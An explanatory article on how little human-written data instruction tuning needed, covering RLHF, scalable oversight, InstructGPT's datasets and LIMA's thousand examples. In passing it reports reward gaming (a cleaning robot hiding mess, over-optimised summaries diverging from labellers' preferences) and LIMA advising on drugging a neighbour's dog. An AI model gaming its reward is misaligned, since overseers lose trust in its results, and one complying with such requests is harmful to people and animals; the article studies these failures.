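# How little human-written data instruction tuning turned out to need

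## What instruction tuning is, and what early safety plans expected of human labels

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that turns a language model that continues text into one that answers requests. Engineers train the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response, so that it learns to produce similar responses. The first such systems relied on paid people to write thousands of responses. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups got much the same change in behaviour from one thousand examples, and later by placing three examples in a prompt without further training.

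Critics dispute what these results show. Some argue that a small dataset teaches a model to sound like an assistant without making it more competent. Others argue that the human work was still done, but elsewhere. The dispute matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because several of its early research programmes treated human judgement as a scarce resource in training a well-behaved machine.

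### From continuing text to answering it

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the OpenAI post that announced InstructGPT, contains a much-used illustration of instruction tuning. InstructGPT is a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions. The post compares the two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," and then similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote a sentence about people who went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see. Linköping University prints both outputs in its course material.

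GPT-3 was continuing the text, as it had been trained to do. A line like that prompt plausibly comes from a list of similar lines, so the most likely continuation is another item. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing the user's task safely and well.

The prediction stage is pretraining, and its product is a base model. The model reads a very large body of text in tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In symbols, it gives a text the probability

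$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

and training raises that probability for the texts in the collection. People wrote those texts, but they wrote them for readers. A human label is something else: a response or a judgement that a person makes for the purpose of training a model. A web page does not count as one, however much work went into it.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and instruction tuning is usually its first step. A person reads an instruction and writes the response a good assistant would give, which is called a demonstration. The model is then trained to predict the next token of the demonstration, the same objective as in pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper. They hired 40 contractors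 based on a screening test and used their demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also had to write many of the first prompts, because customers of plain GPT-3 did not often type instructions.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues described two weaknesses of imitation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for which they trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. The training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and it trains the model to copy poor demonstrations as well as good ones. So the next kind of human work is judging responses. A person reads a prompt and two or more model-written responses, then picks the best or ranks them. Each judgement that one response is better than another is called a comparison.

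Nobody can sit beside a training run and judge every attempt. Engineers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the labellers would choose. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and Stiennon and colleagues fitted it by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}}) - r(x,y_{\text{worse}})\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Two responses with equal scores get even odds; a lead of two points means a predicted 88% chance that the labeller prefers the leader. Once the comparisons are in, fitting this model takes no more labelling.

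Then comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. The quantity it maximises is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

in which $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the instruction-tuned model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from that start. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what people compared. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised too hard, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. People label nothing during the optimisation itself. They come back afterwards, to grade the result and to compare the new model's outputs so that the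 cycle can begin again. Comparisons, reward model and optimisation together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Researchers call all of this "alignment". In the papers on instruction tuning, the word means making a model behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they did not claim to have captured "human values". Writers on AI safety usually use "alignment" more broadly, to include whether a system far more capable than its users would still do what they intend. A finding that a thousand examples are enough to align a model in the assistant sense does not settle that question.

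### Three ways for labels to run short

An input is the binding constraint on a result when more of it would improve the result and more of the other inputs would not. In a bakery with idle ovens and no flour, the binding constraint is flour. Few training runs have such a clear single constraint. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and found that doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%.

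"Not enough labels" can also mean different things. Sometimes each label is easy to make, but training takes more of them than anyone can afford. Sometimes a modest number would do, but the people with the expertise to produce them don't have the time. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that non-experts can often give feedback on a result, whereas demonstrations have to come from people who are expert at the task and may cost much more.

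People may also be unable to judge the output at all. Leike and colleagues gave as examples machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, the internal activity of a neural network, and the delayed effects of introducing a gene into an ecosystem. In such cases, spending more on labels only produces more unreliable labels. Leike described this as a ceiling in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, but people's ability to evaluate those tasks does not improve with them. He expected RLHF to start failing once the tasks became too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

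Developers can trade the number of labels against the expertise of the people who write them. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* raises the possibility that large models will learn from fewer samples, in which case the best way to train a powerful system might be to use far fewer and far more expensive labels than developers use today. Total spending on labels could then rise even as the number of labels falls.

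### What researchers expected from 2016 to 2020

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents with machine learning. One of them, called "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body, concerned objectives that take too much time or effort to evaluate often. The paper's main example was an office-cleaning robot. Its designers might want it to satisfy a user who had inspected the office for a few hours, but no user has time to do that for every training example. The robot should also throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would help check this, but it could only be done infrequently. Training therefore relies on signals that are easier to measure, such as visible dirt, which a robot can reduce by hiding the mess.

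Amodei and colleagues discussed semi-supervised reinforcement learning at the most length. In this approach, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, but its designers evaluate it on all of them. The agent must therefore learn which easily observed signals predict the reward. A cleaning robot might learn that asking someone whether the room is clean is a good substitute for a detailed inspection, and later that looking for dirt takes even less effort. They hoped that a robot could learn to clean well from an extremely small number of detailed evaluations, and as a first experiment they proposed showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in simple control tasks. The problem here is the volume of labels, because a person can judge the results but lacks the time to judge them all.

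The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since changed. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, so the concern was how to judge their work. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as separate challenges within scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still gives both definitions, and notes that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

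In 2017 Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both co-written the 2016 paper, joined colleagues at OpenAI and the AI laboratory DeepMind in building a system that needed less human judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) explained that the systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to learn a task, so using human feedback directly as the reward would be "prohibitively expensive". The amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour, taking three to five seconds per comparison. A reward model learned from these choices and scored everything else, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

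On simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. The agents learned substantially on most of the seven games, but with human feedback they never beat the first level of Qbert. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

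Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars of computing for an Atari run. They wrote that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns because the two costs were so close. The estimate is for non-expert labellers judging games, where an untrained person can usually see which clip is better. They also concluded that people generally have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. When the comparisons came only from the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

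In 2018, Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, built a research agenda around this method. They warned readers not to treat it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They assumed that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The first of the five challenges they listed was the amount of feedback. It was unclear whether people could produce or label enough data "within a realistic budget" to train a sufficiently accurate reward model.

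They thought the answer depended on how well models generalise. An agent that had become effective at broad real-world tasks might already have learned concepts close to the ones users want to teach, such as fairness and cooperation, and teaching it a good reward function could then take much less effort than starting from nothing. But an agent without human biases in how it learns might solve tasks in surprising ways, and a large quantity of labelled data might not be enough to correct it. They also suggested using existing video and prose, either through unsupervised pretraining or by paying people to annotate it. They estimated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long in the Internet Movie Database would cost about 50 million dollars.

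Recursive reward modeling was a proposal for training agents to do work that people cannot judge unaided. Agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next agent. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, for example, reading every draft would take a very long time, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, and the user judges the draft with their help. The user does a smaller share of the evaluation in each round. The proposal left open whether small errors would add up from round to round. Bowman and colleagues later tested a very simple kind of assistance by letting people chat with an unreliable language model while they worked on hard tasks. These people did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help.

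OpenAI had meanwhile applied the comparison method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four outputs from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Training on 5,000 such choices was enough to make the model continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Performance was about the same with 10,000 or 20,000 choices, and dropped only with fewer than 5,000.

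Summarisation took up to 60,000 choices and went less well. The tuned models mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, yet labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers had used copying as a quick check for accuracy, and they admitted a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality the labellers had rewarded. With more of the same judgements, the models would presumably still have learned to copy.

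Stiennon and colleagues returned to the problem the next year with 64,832 comparisons and much closer supervision of the people making them. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on the comparisons, wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human-written summaries. Both models were first trained on summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, rather than as labels for training.

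The labelling took thousands of hours. Because of the cost, Stiennon and colleagues could not collect an equal quantity of high-quality demonstrations, so they could not say how well imitation would have done with the same investment. They expected comparisons to scale better than demonstrations on tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a lot of time. They were most interested in extending the method to tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output, and one approach they named was to train models that help people evaluate it.

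## How much human data InstructGPT used

Stiennon and colleagues had used 64,832 comparisons to teach models a single task, summarising. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to whatever OpenAI's customers typed, such as requests for stories, book suggestions or the sentiment of a tweet. Several numbers in their paper could be read as the amount of human data this took. They described about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings, but counted 110,000 items when estimating how much of the data was in English.

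The exact sizes are below. The validation prompts served to check models and choose between them, not to train them.

| Dataset | Training prompts from labellers | Training prompts from customers | Training total | Validation | What labellers added to each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | 1,653 | A written response |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | 17,887 | An ordering of 4 to 9 model outputs |
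| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | 16,185 | Nothing |

The training sets add up to 77,076 and all six sets to 112,801, which is presumably where the 110,000 came from. Neither sum means much, because both combine written responses with rankings and unlabelled prompts. The separate counts are better, but each is also misleading if quoted alone.

### What each count leaves out

The 12,725 demonstrations contain fewer than 12,725 distinct instructions. Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts themselves, and some of these consisted of one general instruction with several query-response pairs. In an example from the appendix, the instruction is "Give the sentiment for a tweet," the queries are tweets, and the responses are "Positive" or "Negative". The researchers turned $K$ such pairs into $K$ training examples, each with a different query to answer and the other $K-1$ pairs in the prompt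 as worked examples.

A labeller who wrote one instruction and labelled five tweets therefore added five prompts to the total. If labellers had produced all 11,295 of their prompts this way, with five per instruction, they would have written only 2,259 instructions. The true figure is unknown because labellers also wrote one-off tasks, and Ouyang and colleagues did not publish how many prompts were of each kind.

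Many of the responses were also very short. The median demonstration was 18 tokens long for prompts written by labellers and 39 tokens for prompts from customers. The labellers' prompts were far longer than the responses, with a median of 324 tokens, probably because they contained worked examples. Multiplying the average lengths by the counts gives a total of about 620,000 tokens for all the demonstrations in the project, including those used for validation, which is about as much text as a few long novels.

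The 33,207 ranked prompts mislead in the opposite direction, because a single ranking contains many comparisons. A labeller who puts $K$ outputs in order has compared

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 pairs for nine. The training set therefore held somewhere between 199,242 and 1,195,452 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues did not report how often labellers ranked four outputs and how often nine, so the range can't be narrowed much, though they did put the number of pairs at an order of magnitude above the number of prompts. They also encouraged labellers to mark similar outputs as ties and then dropped the tied pairs, so even the lower figure is not a strict minimum.

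A million pairs would also represent fewer than a million separate judgements, because some comparisons follow from others. If a labeller ranks output A above B, and B above C, then A also ranks above C. Eight comparisons between neighbouring outputs fix the order of nine outputs and so determine the other 28 pairs. Counting only the neighbouring pairs gives a total between 99,621 and 265,656.

Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent. It fitted the quirks of its training data and did worse on new data. So they kept the pairs from each prompt together and divided their combined loss by $\binom{K}{2}$, which gave a prompt with nine ranked outputs no more weight than a prompt with four. For training purposes, the dataset arguably contained 33,207 examples, one for each prompt.

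Labellers did not label any of the 31,144 prompts used for reinforcement learning. The reward model, trained on their earlier rankings, scored all 256,000 practice episodes, so this stage relied on those rankings but needed no new labels. Customers had typed the prompts into an earlier InstructGPT model, which OpenAI trained only on labellers' demonstrations and offered in beta in early 2021.

The three counts leave out some human judgement. The researchers chose learning rates and batch sizes for reinforcement learning partly by asking people to rate the resulting models. They also started the reward model from a version of GPT-3 already tuned on nine public datasets of questions and reasoning problems, whose answers came largely from people. Those datasets probably made little difference, since the researchers found similar results when they started from plain GPT-3.

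Pretraining the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. Training the model on the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% of the pretraining figure, and the reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. In the checklist attached to the conference version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues stated that they had not reported the labellers' hourly wage or the total they paid them.

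### What the labellers preferred

The same team of about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, produced the training data and judged most of the results. To get the job, they had to write careful responses to delicate prompts and agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

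Labellers liked plain GPT-3 least. GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt did better, the model trained on demonstrations did better still, and the models that also went through reinforcement learning did best. In direct comparisons at the largest size, labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time and to the prompted version 71 ± 4% of the time.

The drop from 85% to 71% deserves more attention than it usually gets, given how little work went into the prompt. Two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, competed to find the best text to place before the user's instruction, each spending an hour with GPT-3. Almeida's entry won on the reward model's scores. Those scores also decided which version of the demonstration-trained model to keep, so neither baseline was quite independent of the 33,207 rankings.

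InstructGPT's best-known result is that labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model about 135 times as large. They still preferred the smaller model when the winning prompt was added to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

Raters preferred the small model's responses, but those responses were not necessarily more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size, though the larger InstructGPT models did better than their GPT-3 counterparts. Reading comprehension also declined. On the SQuADv2 benchmark, without worked examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 out of 100, and the version trained by plain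 reinforcement learning scored 43.7. Mixing pretraining text back into the training raised the score to 59.9, and the model trained this way is the one called InstructGPT.

On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

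Two labellers gave the same verdict 72.6% of the time, about as often as the researchers in the earlier summarisation work had agreed with each other. Chance agreement would be 50%. The test prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier version of it. Its researchers therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

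Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned only the tastes of the 40 training labellers. They hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training labellers. They then divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

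So the preferences carried over at least to other contractors from the same two companies. Of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers called the experiment with new labellers preliminary and did not claim that its results applied to users in general.

### Against a million examples of other tasks

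The paper's most direct evidence that a small dataset can beat a large one is a comparison with FLAN and T0, two collections of public language-processing datasets with written instructions added to each task. The tasks include classification and question answering. FLAN has 1.2 million examples, and the version of T0 in this test has 96 million. The researchers tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and used the reward model to select the best version. The version selected for each collection was trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of demonstrations.

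Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. But InstructGPT was also trained on rankings, so the model trained on demonstrations alone is a fairer comparison. Labellers preferred FLAN to that model 29.8% of the time and T0 to it 26.8% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues described this as "slightly worse", which seems to understate the gap. On a seven-point quality scale, FLAN and T0 did about as well as GPT-3 with the prompt from the hour-long competition.

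However, the comparison changes more than the number of examples. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The demonstrations covered such requests, and their writers worked on the same team as the people who judged the test. The result is good evidence that 12,725 relevant examples can be more useful than 896,000 less relevant ones. It doesn't show that a small number is enough when the examples are equally relevant, because nobody tuned GPT-3 on 896,000 InstructGPT-style demonstrations.

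### Code, French and Swedish

Ouyang and colleagues also reported that InstructGPT followed kinds of instructions that were very rare in its training data, such as those about code or in languages other than English. A classifier marked about 96% of the data as English, and the researchers thought the true share might be 99% or higher. This ability to generalize was potentially the paper's most important claim for anyone worried about a shortage of human labels, because labellers do not have to cover every task if a model can learn to follow instructions in general from English requests for stories and summaries. The researchers wrote that covering every task would be "prohibitively expensive".

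The evidence for it was a handful of examples. The researchers said they did not track the behaviour quantitatively, and that they had cherry-picked the prompts but not the outputs. One prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with more story prompts, much as it had with the moon landing, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English. The researchers noticed that it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

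The code examples are weaker still. When asked what a list does in a short program, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that the researchers admitted was not quite correct. They added that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time. Both models made mistakes in describing a second program, which finds prime numbers. InstructGPT wrote that the list of primes initially contains 2, but it starts empty.

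Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 could already do these tasks if the user prompted it carefully. The tendency to treat the prompt as a request seems to have carried over to French and code. That would still be useful, and it fits the examples, but it is a smaller claim than learning new tasks without supervision. Measuring it would have required prompts in other languages and people able to grade the answers. The researchers generally told labellers to skip items that required expertise they lacked, although some labellers used a translation service for simple instructions.

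The paper also describes a case where the trained behavior did not generalize as hoped. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories about the benefits. The researchers suspected that it accepted false premises because few training prompts contained any, and they expected that deliberately collecting more such prompts would greatly reduce the problem.

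### No search for a minimum

The human data used for InstructGPT was enough to produce its results, but those results don't show how much of the data was necessary, because Ouyang and colleagues never trained the same model on a half or a tenth of the demonstrations. Comparing the successive models from plain GPT-3 to InstructGPT doesn't answer the question either, since each step changes the kind of human input as well as the amount.

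The appendices report many other variations, including three model sizes, a range of learning rates, different penalties for drifting from the starting model, and different amounts of pretraining text. The researchers trained for up to 16 passes over the demonstrations and found that people preferred the results of repeated passes, even though the model's predictions on validation data got worse after the first. But these passes repeated the same examples rather than adding new ones. Training the smallest model for longer with reinforcement learning did not help, and the researchers left it to future work whether more distinct prompts, which carry no human labels, would change that.

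The InstructGPT paper's appendices plot quality against the number of distinct examples, but only for FLAN and T0. The reward model's score for the FLAN model stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. Nobody plotted such a curve for the demonstrations, although Stiennon and colleagues had already published one for comparisons in their summarisation work.

The accuracy of the reward model gives a hint about the rankings, but it points both ways. At 72.4%, the model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have, which might suggest that further rankings had little left to teach. Whether that is so depends on why labellers disagreed. Suppose that on every pair the same share $q$ of labellers sides with the majority. Two labellers then agree with probability

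$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

and an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that $q$ is about 0.84. A perfect reward model, which always picked the majority's choice, would be right 84% of the time, leaving more than 11 points to gain. Now suppose instead that labellers were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. They would again agree about 72.6% of the time, but no reward model could be right more often than that, and this one would already have reached its limit. The published figures fit either case, and even in the first, the missing accuracy might have come from a larger reward model and not from more labels.

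## The case that pretraining has already done the work: LIMA's thousand examples

Ouyang and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of demonstrations that would be enough. In May 2023, a group based mostly at Meta tried a round number, 1,000. In *LIMA* (short for "Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on those demonstrations, with no comparisons, reward model or reinforcement learning.

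"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" presents its model as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text in the style of a textbook, a forum joker or a list of prompts. It can also write in the style of a helpful assistant, and on this view instruction tuning only selects that style. When GPT-3 responded to the request about the moon landing with more requests, it used the wrong format, regardless of what it had learned about the Moon.

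LIMA infers from this hypothesis that "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model sufficiently, and it tests that prediction. If a small set had failed badly, that would have counted against the hypothesis. Success is weaker evidence for it, because a small set would also succeed if the test mostly rewarded format. The paper also doesn't quantify "sufficiently", which caused some of the later argument.

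### Where the thousand examples came from

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts, with all the responses in the style of a helpful AI assistant. They took most of the examples from websites.

| Source | Examples | Average prompt, in tokens | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
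| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 40 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer sites. The researchers dropped five niche sites and sampled evenly from two groups, 75 sites on science and technology and 99 on everything else, such as cooking and travel. Within each group, they used a sampling temperature of 3 to keep big sites from crowding out small ones. Under the usual definition of temperature, a site's chance of being chosen is proportional to the cube root of its size, so a site with 1,000 times as many questions as another is only ten times as likely to be chosen.

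LIMA took the highest-scoring questions from each site that made sense from the title alone, and paired each with its top answer if that answer scored at least 10. A program then removed answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, written in the first person, or mentioned other answers. It also removed links and images. These rules select for style at least as much as for accuracy.

For wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, LIMA picked a category at random and then an article within it. The title became the prompt and the article became the response, with "This article" at the start changed to "The following answer". Reddit's most popular answers are often jokes, so LIMA took more care there. It used 150 hand-picked stories and poems for training, and 70 questions from another Reddit forum only as test prompts.

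The introduction to the LIMA paper mentions 250 manually written examples, but its table of sources shows 200. The other 50 came from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. Zhou and colleagues chose 50 tasks, such as summarising and paraphrasing, took one random example from each, and lightly edited some of them. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the figure of 250 when they described the dataset in *Long Is More for Alignment*.

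So the researchers wrote 200 of the responses themselves. The forum answers and wikiHow articles, as web pages, do not count as human labels.

LIMA's dataset has about a thirteenth as many examples as InstructGPT's 12,725 training demonstrations, but about as much text. Multiplying the average lengths by the number of examples gives about 685,000 tokens of responses for LIMA and roughly 620,000 for InstructGPT. The comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently and Zhou and colleagues cut off anything beyond 2,048 tokens. A model in training learns from every token of a response, so a thousand long answers are not obviously less training than thirteen thousand short ones. More than half of LIMA's response text came from the 200 wikiHow articles, and about a tenth from the researchers' own answers.

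The base model was LLaMA 65B, which Meta had released earlier that year. Training ran for 15 passes over the data in batches of 32 examples, or about 470 updates to the model. The researchers then read responses to 50 development prompts and chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes.

LIMA's researchers chose a checkpoint by hand because perplexity, the usual automatic measure, was misleading. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and when it rises on text held back from training, the model is normally overfitting. But as LIMA's perplexity on held-back Stack Exchange answers rose during training, the quality of its responses, as graded by ChatGPT, also rose. InstructGPT's researchers had found much the same thing when they trained on their data for repeated passes.

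### 300 prompts and five rivals

For the main test, the researchers collected one response per prompt from LIMA and each of five other systems. Crowd workers compared two responses to a prompt and marked one as significantly better, or neither. Alpaca 65B was the same LLaMA model that LIMA was built on, but Zhou and colleagues had trained it on 52,000 model-written examples. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The other three were Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4, as they stood in April 2023.

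LIMA's best-known results are that its responses were equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. The abstract of *LIMA* says "either equivalent or strictly preferred", but readers who see the percentages without that phrase will take them for win rates. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critical post on the discussion forum LessWrong, separates wins from losses. In the table below, ties are the remaining cases, and the last column excludes them.

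| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA better or neither | LIMA's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 67% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 56% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 24% |

By the same measure, GPT-4's responses were equal or better 82% of the time, and they won more than three times as often as they lost.

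The results in the middle of the table are also less certain than they look. If each of the 300 prompts counts as one independent judgment, LIMA's nine-point lead over DaVinci003 and its nine-point deficit to Bard each have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus ten points. The clear findings are that LIMA beat Alpaca and lost to Claude and GPT-4.

LIMA's win over Alpaca is the most informative result because it is the only comparison between models with the same pretraining. The two differed in their tuning data, and LIMA's 1,000 selected examples beat Alpaca's 52,000 generated ones. The other models LIMA was compared with had different base models, so GPT-4's advantage, for example, could come from better pretraining, more post-training or both, and the study cannot separate them. Zhou and colleagues presented LIMA as measuring the relative importance of pretraining and tuning, but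 they never held the tuning data fixed while varying the pretraining of a full-sized model.

The test prompts probably helped LIMA somewhat, because most of them were written by close colleagues of the people who wrote prompts for its training. The researchers had split into two groups, one writing training prompts and the other writing 230 of the 300 test prompts. They acknowledge in a footnote that the groups were in significant contact before this work and that the data shows shared assumptions.

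To check the judges, the researchers measured agreement on 50 shared examples, giving full credit for the same verdict and half credit when only one judge called a tie. Two crowd workers scored 82%, and a crowd worker paired with GPT-4 scored 78%. The measure is generous, since two people choosing among the three options at random would score about 56%. Using GPT-4 as the judge for the whole study gave broadly the same results, and GPT-4 picked LIMA's response over its own 19% of the time.

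### Fifty responses and thirty risky prompts

A preference only ranks two responses, and both may be bad, so Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 random LIMA responses individually. They rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, and found that the other six failed to do what the prompt required.

For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training data contained an example with a related format, such as another request for advice or a letter. The researchers added 13 prompts to the seven that had no close match. The resulting 20 included a request for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin. Nine of the 20 responses were excellent, seven passed and four failed. The researchers concluded that LIMA generalises well beyond its training data. With only 20 prompts, though, a failure rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 44%.

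Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples involved a toxic or malicious request. The researchers answered each with a partial or full refusal and explained why. When tested on 30 sensitive prompts from the test set, LIMA responded safely to 24. It did worse when the user meant harm, responding safely to six of ten such prompts, compared with 18 of the other 20.

LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to answer unsafely when the bad intent was implicit. When a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would look natural, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and discussed the dosage. Thirteen examples had taught the model to refuse some requests, but it still complied with four in ten malicious ones, which is too many for a public assistant.

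### Diversity, quality and quantity

The researchers then tested which properties of the data mattered. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, with 2,000 examples because training was less stable with 1,000. Each model wrote five responses to every test prompt, and ChatGPT graded their helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of prompt diversity, Zhou and colleagues compared a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers with one trained on wikiHow articles. Both sources have good responses, but every wikiHow prompt is a how-to question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. They acknowledged that the sources may differ in other ways, and average length is an obvious one.

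LIMA tested the effect of data quality by training one model on filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on unfiltered ones. The first model scored about half a point higher. The filters had removed first-person answers and answers of unusual length as well as low-rated ones, so "quality" here includes conformity to the assistant's style.

The quantity result seems to answer the question InstructGPT left open. The researchers repeatedly doubled the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples, up to a 16-fold increase, and the score stayed flat. They inferred that alignment depends on varied prompts and good responses, and that more examples alone need not improve it.

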